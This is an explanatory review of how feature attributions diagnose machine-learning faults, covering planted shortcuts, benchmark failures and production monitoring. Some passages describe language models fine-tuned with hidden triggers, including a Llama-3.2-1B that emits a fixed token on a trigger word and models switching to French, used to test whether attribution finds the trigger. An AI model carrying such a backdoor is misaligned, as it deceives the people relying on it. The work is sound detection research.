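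| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Attribution maps seem to have made people less confident in the spurious model, but not enough for them to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The researchers advise practitioners to start from a suspected signal, choose inputs that contain it, and compute the attribution for the class it is supposed to indicate. A program could easily follow those steps once it had a suspected signal.

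### False alarms

High attribution on a suspicious object is weak evidence that a model learned to use it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help predict the animal. The third had no watermarks.

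The networks trained on the first version did learn the shortcut. Their ranking score, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The attributions barely reflected this difference between the networks. Under all five methods tested, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present, whichever version the network had learned from. Whether the watermark was present in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

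Clark and colleagues explain this by salience, meaning bright pixels and sharp edges. To test this, they reversed the colour code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The networks performed about as well as before, but the gradient-based version of SHAP now gave the watermark below-average attribution. This makes sense for methods like integrated gradients, which multiply a pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline.

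Some of these attributions may still be right about individual outputs. Networks trained on images without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on images where most dogs and few cats had one, so the watermark probably disturbed their predictions. An attribution can correctly identify an object that changed an output without showing that the model learned to rely on it. A program that treated every highlighted watermark as a learned shortcut would try to repair models that don't have that fault.

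### A classifier instead of a human reader

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that attributions can contain evidence of an unknown fault even if people cannot see it. They also argue that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task, the unknown-signal measure gave nearly the same score to a map of pure noise (0.996) as to an ideal map (0.991).

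Their own test replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each of three signals (a square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the attribution maps of 70 networks of each kind. It then had to decide, from single maps, which of the remaining networks were spurious. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The results for integrated gradients on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes were:

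| Signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

"Unrelated" images neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it marked. The classifier still recognised nearly every spurious network from its maps of unrelated 3D shapes, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

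This result is compatible with the 2022 user study, because "unknown" means something different in each test. The participants without a warning had never heard of the signal. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same fault, so someone had to know about the fault to create the training data. A system could build a library of likely faults this way, but it would catch a new one only if the classifier could generalise from squares and stripes to, say, hospital tags. The images were also very simple, so it is unclear whether the method would work on photographs or X-rays.

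### Tests with exact answers

Even when a model clearly relies on a planted feature, nobody knows exactly how much credit each input should get. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network tests one kind of behaviour, as a unit test checks one function of a program. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others.

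The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| Shapley values by sampling orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| LIME, ordinary regression | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |

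KernelSHAP and the method that samples feature orders both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them on cancelling features probably comes from sampling error. Some of the remaining error is not a mistake, because Lee and colleagues calculate the expected answer by setting inputs to a baseline, and an exact Shapley value can differ from that answer when features interact.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to reply with a fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that did this most reliably, deleting each word in turn put all of the attribution on the trigger. Sampling Shapley orders put 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. In a version that responded less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger. Deletion, the simplest test, worked best when the model depended strongly on a single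 word, but it would miss a trigger made up of two words if either was enough on its own.

One of the tests exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library for attribution. Its version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline, had an error of 62.9 on a network where the error should have been close to zero. Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. A self-correcting system could run tests like these on its own attribution software before relying on a diagnosis.

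Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, show that attribution can go badly wrong when it explains the wrong quantity. Some networks that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking, output a list of coordinates. A fixed final step, the decoder, then keeps only the direction, so the outputs (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same prediction. Attribution methods usually explain the raw coordinates, so they can credit an input that only scales up the coordinates without changing the direction.

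To measure this, Bin Zaqy and Bent built images with two halves. One half determined the direction and the other only the length, and each had its own branch of the network, so the length half could not affect the predicted direction. Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's internal activations and their gradients, assigned 50% of its attribution to the length half when the task was to predict an angle, and 72% when it was to predict a direction in three dimensions. Across all the tasks and standard gradient methods they tried, the length half received between 24% and 72%. Its share fell below 0.1% when they attributed only changes that remain after decoding. Versions of LIME adapted to directions assigned the length half between 5% and 18%.

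The 72% is not a typical error rate for attribution, because the standard and corrected versions of Grad-CAM gave almost the same results when a single network processed both halves. In a more controlled series, the gap between the methods shrank by 38% as the two branches shared more of their internal features. The experiment mainly shows the risk of explaining an intermediate number instead of the final prediction.

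Planted faults can also test attribution to components. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with a planted trigger that makes them continue in French. In a late layer of one model, three internal features were often among the 20 with the highest attributions for choosing French over English, two of them on 92% of prompts. These features took part in producing the French text, but intervening on them did not effectively control the behaviour. A repair program that simply edited the top-ranked components would have made its edits in the wrong place.

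### Errors caused by something missing

An input attribution can point to a tag in an image, but a model that relies on the tag also makes mistakes when it is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to every training image of a sheep but to none of the cow images. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows.

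For one such error, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the sheep, which suggests that the network was looking at the right thing. Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training images instead. They scored the influence of each training image on the error by

S = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

where L is the loss and the gradients show how it changes with each of the network's weights. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that reduces the loss on one image also reduces it on the other. A negative score marks a training image that makes the error worse. They then calculated how sensitive S is to each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the regions responsible for its influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

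In another case, the network mistook a sheep for a dog. The most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog.

Bacha and George also tested the maps by altering training images. They kept the 20% of an image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network for one more step on the result. Over 1,000 pairs of images, this lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.083. The maps therefore contain information about what the network learns from an image, which could help explain how it came to depend on a feature.

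The method needs the training data and the correct label for the error, and someone still has to recognise that a red square has nothing to do with sheep. The comparison with input attribution covers only Grad-CAM, which doesn't use a baseline. SHAP with patched sheep as its baseline might have attributed some of the prediction to the empty corner, but choosing that baseline would require someone to already suspect the square.

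### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults are usually stronger and simpler than natural ones. The 2022 models with planted signals changed more than 85% of their answers when the signal appeared, and each relied on one signal with a clear position. In the pneumonia X-rays, the traces of the hospital were spread over most of the image. Attributions failed to detect blur, which suggests they have more trouble with diffuse signals like these.

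A planted tag is also irrelevant by design, whereas a natural shortcut can be partly legitimate. In the pneumonia data, for example, the hospital was somewhat informative about the risk. Experiments with planted tags therefore can't test whether a system can separate the useful part of a signal from the harmful part.

For these reasons, a method that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. Missing an obvious planted fault is usually stronger evidence than finding one, but artificial models can also be unfairly hard. For example, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on cancelling features in the hand-built network but 0.060 in a trained one, probably because training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. Detection rates also depend on which faults experimenters plant, so they cannot show how often attributions would catch a deployed model's faults.

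### Replacing the experimenter's suspicion

An automated system would need a source of hypotheses to replace the experimenter's knowledge of the planted fault. Once it has a hypothesis, it may not need attribution to test it. It can add the suspected signal to inputs that lack it and count how often the prediction changes, which is how the spurious score works.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process for text classifiers, but doesn't use attributions to find suspect patterns. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second one checks the edits. If the classifier's confidence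 in the associated label drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

They tried this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had already identified several shortcuts in such classifiers, so they had something close to a known answer. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the older models BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six respectively. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data. For film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" are legitimate evidence of the reviewer's opinion, the procedure flagged none of the 13 patterns tested as shortcuts.

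In the LIME study, crowd workers picked out the irrelevant words. Here a language model makes that judgement, because it is told to keep the correct answer unchanged when it removes a pattern. If the removal changes the prediction but not the correct answer, relying on that pattern was unjustified. The language model can be wrong, and in a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct answer.

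A system could also check whether its model is relying less on legitimate evidence. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes an attribution method for concepts in images and tests it by planting shortcuts of increasing strength and measuring the total attribution to a fixed list of real concepts. That total fell along with the model's accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Such a decline could warn of an unknown shortcut without identifying it, if the system has an earlier or healthier model for comparison.

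Ravuru and Srivastava note that their procedure can find only shortcuts that a simple true-or-false program can express, so it misses shortcuts such as a writing style or a topic. Their edits may also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur together, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of any one of them.

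## What attributions show about errors nobody planted

Because the cause of a natural error isn't known in advance, researchers can instead check whether an attribution fits what else they know about the model, or whether acting on the attribution gives a better result.

### Language-model failures on standard benchmarks

In April 2026, Tan and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to failures on four public benchmarks. They collected 926 failures and searched each for a usable pair of tokens, the wrong one the model chose and a right one that would have led back to a correct answer.

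| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable token pair | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Working as an agent with apps and tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The failing models were small versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion weights for the agent tasks and 0.6 billion for the rest. Much larger models may fail differently.

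For each pair, Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits. This method starts with the difference at the output and works backwards through the network, dividing each layer's share among the states that fed into it. A token's score is positive if it supported the wrong choice and negative if it supported the right one.

One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a negative attribution score for that comma, but it did not. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its score was clearly negative.

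This pattern, in which the model gives too little weight to a relevant token, was the most common on all four benchmarks. Among 20 instruction-following failures examined more closely, it accounted for 70% alone and 25% combined with too much weight on an irrelevant token. The other 5% came from an irrelevant token alone. Irrelevant tokens played a larger part in the code and agent tasks. In one coding task, a function had to accept two numbers in either order, but the model started counting from the first number instead of the smaller one. An irrelevant "(a" earlier in the prompt had a high attribution score for that choice.

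On every benchmark except mathematics, the input-token scores alone revealed a pattern in most of the usable cases. For the other cases, Tan and colleagues built attribution graphs, which trace the scores from layer to layer. Even then, many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained. In a first round of labelling, two annotators named a pattern for 18 of 21 instruction-following failures but only 5 of 16 mathematics failures. In one of the unexplained cases, the model continued "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1. The model probably made an error in the calculation rather than using the wrong tokens, and token scores cannot show a calculation.

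These patterns are partly a matter of judgement. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on whether the attribution explained a failure in 47% to 71% of cases, and on the type of pattern in 39% to 58%. Agreement rose to 88% and 83% after the discussion, but this was measured only on the code failures. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its percentages imply about 145 usable failures outside the agent tasks, but an appendix meant to cover all of them has 57. In 34 of those 57, the input scores alone revealed a pattern.

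### Help from larger models and people

People and other models did much of the diagnosis before the attribution began. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed which token was the first wrong one, and they were given the correct answer where the benchmark supplied it. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four picked tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89% of cases. Human annotators then approved 86% to 97% of those choices.

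Tan and colleagues also had to find a replacement token. They first tried the failing model's ten most likely tokens, then those of a larger Qwen3 model, and finally worked one out by hand. They dropped about two thirds of the instruction-following and agent failures because no replacement met their requirement. They had already dropped 43% of the code failures because the helpers could not settle on which token was wrong.

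A self-correcting system would have to supply all this help itself. One of the four helpers has about 200 times as many weights as the smaller failing model, which could hardly have done that helper's job. The selection also favours failures that depend on a single token. Errors that build up over several steps mostly fall outside the study, and Tan and colleagues leave them to future work.

Which token is chosen as the right one seems to matter less. When three other plausible tokens were tried for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the wrong choice stayed the same.

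### Masking the top-ranked tokens

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted tokens affected the output. In 60 failures, they masked the tokens in order of attribution until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. Ranking the tokens by plain gradients instead took 3.7 tokens and worked in 97% of cases.

The attributions therefore found tokens that helped to cause the wrong choice, and did so faster than gradients. The paper calls this a "fix rate", but the test recorded only whether the model moved away from the wrong token, not whether it then gave the right answer. It also did not compare the results with masking random tokens. Masking does not directly address the most common fault, in which the model gives too little weight to a word such as "commas". It removes tokens that supported the error but does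 not directly increase the weight of the neglected word.

Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the instruction-following failures, and their attributions shifted towards the right token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But part of the shift follows from the method. The scores roughly add up to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong tokens, so if a larger model prefers the right token, its scores must shift towards that token overall. It is more informative that the instruction itself counted against the error in the larger models, but not in the smallest one.

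The failures did not fall into clear types in the attribution graphs. Tan and colleagues grouped 23 of them by how the scores built up through the layers, but the groups did not match where the scores came from. The sharpest changes were mostly between layers 20 and 26 of a 28-layer model. The researchers suggested editing the last six to eight layers to correct such failures, but did not test this.

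### A neglected feature in an earthquake model

Neglect also occurs in models with only a few features. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained boosted trees to predict where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways towards a riverbank or similar drop. The data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Each site had four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest drop, the slope and the strength of the shaking. The model was 82.5% accurate on held-out sites.

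Engineers do not expect this kind of sliding where the groundwater is deeper than about 5 metres. Yet for a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model gave a 91% probability of sliding. These were the SHAP values, in log-odds:

| Feature | Value at the site | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest drop | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

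Kumar points out that an engineer would probably find this explanation reasonable, since the site seems close to a drop, steep and strongly shaken. The deep groundwater, which makes the prediction unacceptable, ranks last. SHAP ranked it correctly, because it lowered the score only slightly. Its effect would have had to be about 20 times as large to reverse the prediction. A program that investigated the top-ranked feature would look at the distance to the drop and might never get to the groundwater.

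Kumar found the violation with a solver, a program that takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. The conditions described every tree in the model, a site with deep groundwater, and a prediction of sliding. The solver also found violations of three other rules, one of which covers sites with weak shaking that are more than 2.5 km from a drop. Testing 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs revealed no violation of that rule, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a strip 5 metres wide, so few real sites would be affected.

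SHAP did help reveal another fault. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk, but a plot of the SHAP values for shaking across many sites showed a sharp drop between 0.42 g and 0.52 g. Each site's explanation looked reasonable on its own. A system that stores its attributions and compares them across cases could detect such a fault, provided it had the expected direction of the curve to check against.

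The groundwater example is a single case, and its site is a combination of values that the solver produced, so nobody knows whether real ground with those values would have slid. The example does show that the model broke the rule and that the SHAP ranking would not have drawn attention to the violation.

Correcting the model made it less accurate. Kumar retrained the trees so that the risk could only rise with shaking and only fall with distance and groundwater depth. This satisfied the rule about shaking but none of the others, and accuracy fell to 69.3%. A different kind of model with constraints on all four features satisfied three rules at 67.2% accuracy. It still narrowly broke the groundwater rule, because the constraint controlled the direction of the effect but didn't make it large enough.

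### Large errors in sales forecasts

Attributions may also look similar whether a prediction is right or wrong. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) studied a model that predicts monthly sales for the stores of Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer, from 45 features. The features that LIME ranked highest were similar for large errors and for reasonable forecasts. This is understandable, since LIME explains the forecast and store size matters to almost any sales forecast. LIME's linear approximation also added its own error, which could be large because sales were typically in the millions.

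They therefore developed a method that uses the true sales figure:

1. Call an error large if it exceeds Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where a quarter of all errors are below Q₁ and three quarters are below Q₃. If Q₁ is 10 and Q₃ is 30, for example, the threshold is 60.
2. Use LIME to select the most important features of the badly predicted case.
3. Replace their values with random ones from the range that is normal among well-predicted cases, and run the model again.
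4. Keep the altered cases whose forecasts are within the threshold of the true sales. For each feature, report the average value in those cases, plus or minus one standard deviation.

The result is a range for each feature within which the forecast would have been reasonable. For one large error, the ranges were:

| Feature | Actual value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
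| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
| Employees | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor area | 2,014 | 972–1,725 |

All five values are above their ranges, and higher values go with higher predicted sales, so the model probably overestimated the sales of a large store. This is more informative than LIME's ranking, but it does not reveal the cause of the error. The training data might have contained too few large stores, or something outside the 45 features might have reduced that month's sales. Lucic and colleagues assume that large errors come from unusual feature values, but the ranges do not test that assumption. The ranges also cannot be used to correct the error, because entering a smaller floor area would only describe a different store.

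In a study with 75 participants, people who saw these explanations answered 81.1% of factual questions about the model's predictions correctly. They also reported understanding the large errors better than a control group did. The study shows that people can follow the explanations, but Lucic and colleagues did not use them to improve the model. The method also needs the true sales, so it works only once those are known. From the model, it needs only the outputs in principle, although Lučić (2022) notes in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* that the evaluation was specific to one kind of model.

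### Missed phishing emails

In other cases, a person proposes the cause after reading a few attributions and looking for a common theme. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did this with language models they had trained to detect spam and phishing. Their best model, based on Gemma 2 9B, was 91.3% accurate on a mixture of three email collections. It tended to miss spam that looked like a professional newsletter or a technical discussion. In one newsletter, SHAP showed "Security" and "Industry News" pushing the model towards "legitimate" and outweighing "FREE" and "SPONSOR", which pushed towards "spam".

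From examples like this, they concluded that the model had learned to treat a professional style as a sign of legitimacy. They traced this to the formal style of the Enron emails, a collection of corporate messages from the early 2000s, although the model had also trained on the two other collections.

The explanation is plausible, but Bobe and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would be to rewrite spam in a professional style, keep the scam unchanged, and count how often the model's answer changes. Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure for text classifiers makes edits of this kind. Bobe and colleagues also identified attention heads that seemed to specialise in threats or suspicious links, and described this as a direct causal link. But they only compared attention patterns and did not switch any heads off.

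Wrong labels make the diagnosis even less certain. When the researchers used the same Gemma model to check the data, its confident predictions differed from 9,834 of the 54,743 labels (18%). Some of these labels were clearly wrong, such as a "legitimate" label on a classic advance-fee scam. People did not check most of the others, and if the model is biased towards professional style, its audit would be too. A newsletter counted as missed spam could be a legitimate email with the wrong label, in which case the model made no error.

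The paper also gives two opposite meanings for the sign of a SHAP value. In its formula, a positive value is evidence of spam, but in its discussion of the examples, a positive value is evidence of a legitimate email. A person can usually work out the intended meaning from words like "FREE", but a program that used the wrong meaning could strengthen a feature it was supposed to weaken.

Bobe and colleagues suggest automating the search by summing SHAP values over thousands of failures and ranking the features that most often contribute. This would reduce the dependence on a few hand-picked examples, but the wrong labels would still affect the results, and single words may not capture something as diffuse as a professional style.

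### Duplicate features in malware detectors

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that SHAP alone cannot show whether a detector has learned genuine signs of malicious software. Their argument concerns detectors in general, not just detectors' errors. A program file's features, such as its text strings and byte frequencies, are strongly related because they all depend on how the file was built and compressed. Both marginal and conditional removal have trouble with related features.

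For conditional removal, they calculate how much credit goes to features the detector ignores. If m features carry the same information and the detector uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/m of the credit. For two features that are merely correlated, where the detector uses B and ignores R, the value of R is

φ_R = ½ · (average score of files with this value of R − average score of all files)

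Suppose the average score is 0.5 overall and 0.8 among files that share this file's value of R. The unused feature gets +0.15. In a different collection, where the average among such files is 0.3, the same feature gets −0.10 for the same file and the same detector. A program that used conditional values to find the cause of a false alarm could therefore attribute the alarm to a feature that played no part in it, or rule that feature out, depending on which files it used for comparison.

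Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of 20 features to a public malware dataset. With one type of boosted-tree detector, the total attribution of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the predicted half, while the copies received 2.26. Accuracy did not change. With a second type, the drop varied widely, and some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution.

They present the detector as fixed, with only the explanation changing. But they also explain the results by how the trees choose between identical columns, which happens during training. If they retrained the detectors with the copies, some trees probably used a copy instead of the original, and SHAP would have been right to credit it. The experiment would then have the same problem as the tag and the printed code, where training determines which of two interchangeable features a model uses.

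In both cases, a strong signal can rank low because its credit is split across many columns, as happened with the four patches of the metal tag. Treating related columns as one feature reduces the problem, but someone has to know which columns belong together.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A plausible explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice when a model is wrong. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether Shapley values improve people's decisions. They recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on subjects such as card fraud, loans and health in pregnancy. Participants saw a model's risk score, decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence. Some cases had no explanation, and the rest had a bar chart of the four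 features with the largest Shapley values, under one of eight definitions that differed in how they replaced absent features.

The first two columns of figures are odds ratios relative to giving no explanation, so 1 means no difference. The last column shows how often the fast estimates used in the study agreed with a slower, more accurate calculation on which feature was most important.

| Replacement for absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Same top feature |
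|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 90% |
| Average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 83% |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 86% |
| Marginal removal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 82% |
| Conditional removal | 0.99 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Values that would change the decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 53% |
| Examples with chosen model scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 90% |

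None of the eight definitions reliably changed how often people were right. If people decided correctly 80% of the time without an explanation, these odds ratios would mean they did so between 75% and 83% of the time with one. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the highest odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit.

Several definitions did make people more confident. The two that raised confidence most, conditional removal and values that would change the decision, also had the least accurate estimates. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between definitions to their meaning, but estimation errors may have contributed for these two. Either way, participants' confidence was a poor indicator of the explanation's quality.

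Standard automatic measures of explanation quality did not predict people's responses either. None was positively associated with confidence or with how clear people found an explanation. One such measure is how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the top-ranked features are removed. Explanations that gave most of the credit to a few features tended to go with lower confidence, although many researchers consider them easier to understand.

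These results differ somewhat from the study of 200 people and planted signals, where attribution maps slightly lowered people's ratings of a faulty model. But participants in that study judged a whole model, while the participants here judged individual cases and could rely on the model's score. When that score was far from the truth, they were much less likely to decide correctly (odds ratio 0.19), but their confidence fell much less (0.80). The published analysis does not separate out the effect of explanations on cases the model got wrong, so it does not show whether attributions help people catch a model's errors.

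## Watching deployed models through their attributions

Kumar found the earthquake model's faulty response to shaking only by comparing SHAP values across many sites. This kind of comparison is easy to repeat with a deployed model, because new cases keep arriving and its developers can save attributions from a period when it worked well. A monitoring program computes attributions for that reference period and for recent cases, and raises an alarm if the two sets differ too much.

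Such alarms are most useful when labels arrive late. In *Monitoring feature attributions*, Taly and Sato (2021) describe the practice at Google and give fraud detection, lending and online advertising as examples where the true outcome may not be known for days, weeks or months. A program can compute attributions of the output from the model and its inputs alone, so it can compare these attributions without waiting for labels.

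### A rule based on rankings

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes the exact rule behind its alarm. The monitoring service first combines the SHAP values of many cases into one number per feature. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* offers three ways to do this, one of which is the average size of the values, ignoring their sign. The service then ranks the features in the training data and in the live data, and compares the two rankings with a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

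nDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here fᵢ is the feature in position i of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the rankings agree, and the service raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates the rule with an invented model for college admissions:

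| Feature | Attribution in training data | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions test score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| School grades | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The training order gives 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2, or about 1.04. The live order is the reverse, which gives 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2, or about 0.72. Dividing the live figure by the training figure gives a score of 0.69, so the service raises an alert.

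Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, chose this score because a drop in rank counts for more if the feature had a high attribution in training. But the live attributions affect the score only through the order of the features. If they were 0.70, 0.06 and 0.05, school grades would have lost 88% of their attribution, but the score would still be 1 because the order would not have changed. Swapping only the test score and the grades gives 0.93, which is also too high to trigger an alert.

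The logged alert has no field for a feature name either, because the score combines all the features, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. An operator can find out which feature moved by checking the individual SHAP values that the service also publishes, listed in AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. AWS closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, and does not plan to add new capabilities.

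### A failure at Google

In October 2019, an alert told Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer who worked on content recommendations, that one feature of a model had suddenly become less important. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Gruia quickly retrained the model, which then relied more on two other features, and its accuracy recovered. The feature that had become less important came from a separate team, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing in many cases.

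The monitoring service Google released to its cloud customers in 2021 compares each feature's average absolute attribution with a reference value, so its alerts show which feature's attribution has changed. Taly and Sato point out that the difference is in the same units as the prediction, which makes it easier to judge whether a change is large enough to matter. They also recommend monitoring the inputs directly.

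This is one success story from a company that sells the service, and it includes no rate of false or missed alarms. Counting missing values would probably have revealed the same failure, but the attributions also showed that the model depended heavily on the missing feature. Retraining the model compensated for the missing feature but did not restore it.

### Monitoring the loss in a hospital

When labels arrive soon enough, a program can monitor loss attributions, which are positive for features that increase the error. *Explainable AI for Trees* applies this method to a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. The data covered 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features over four years. The researchers trained the model on the first year and simulated deployment on the other three.

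Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap had no visible effect on the model's overall error because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms, but the loss attribution of the "room 6" feature changed clearly from negative to positive. Monitoring the inputs might also have missed the swap if the two rooms were equally busy.

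The same plots revealed two problems that nobody had planted:

- The general anaesthesia feature briefly added to the error. A fault in the electronic records had left the field blank for some procedures at one hospital.
- A feature for a heart procedure, atrial fibrillation ablation, gradually changed from reducing the error to increasing it. New catheters and specialised staff had made the procedure faster, so the relation the model had learned was out of date.

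The plots showed which feature was involved and when, and the researchers found the causes by going back to the hospital. They did not test a repair. They examined selected plots by eye, so the results do not show how many false alarms an automatic threshold would raise across 2,185 features.

### Tracing corrupted inputs at Meta

Meta's models for choosing advertisements train continually on users' responses, so a corrupted feature can also damage later versions of a model. If the corruption makes a prediction too high, the system shows an advertisement it would otherwise have left out. Users are less likely to respond to it, and their responses then become training data.

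In *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) detect a problem by comparing the number of responses the model predicted with the number that occurred. This step uses labels. They then look for the responsible features without labels:

1. Take 10,000 cases from the time of the problem and 10,000 from an earlier time, preferably the same hour on the previous day, and run the same saved version of the model on both sets.
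2. Replace one feature at a time with its default value and record the change in the prediction on a logarithmic scale. If a predicted probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, the size of the change is ln 2, or 0.69.
3. Multiply the median size of the nonzero changes by the share of cases with a nonzero change. A feature that matters in 60% of cases, with a median change of 0.5, has an importance of 0.3. If a broken pipeline halves that share, its importance falls to 0.15.
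4. Rank the features by how much their importance has changed, and show the top 30 to an expert.

The default is the value that replaces missing data during training, so the altered inputs are less unusual for the model than a grey patch on an X-ray would be.

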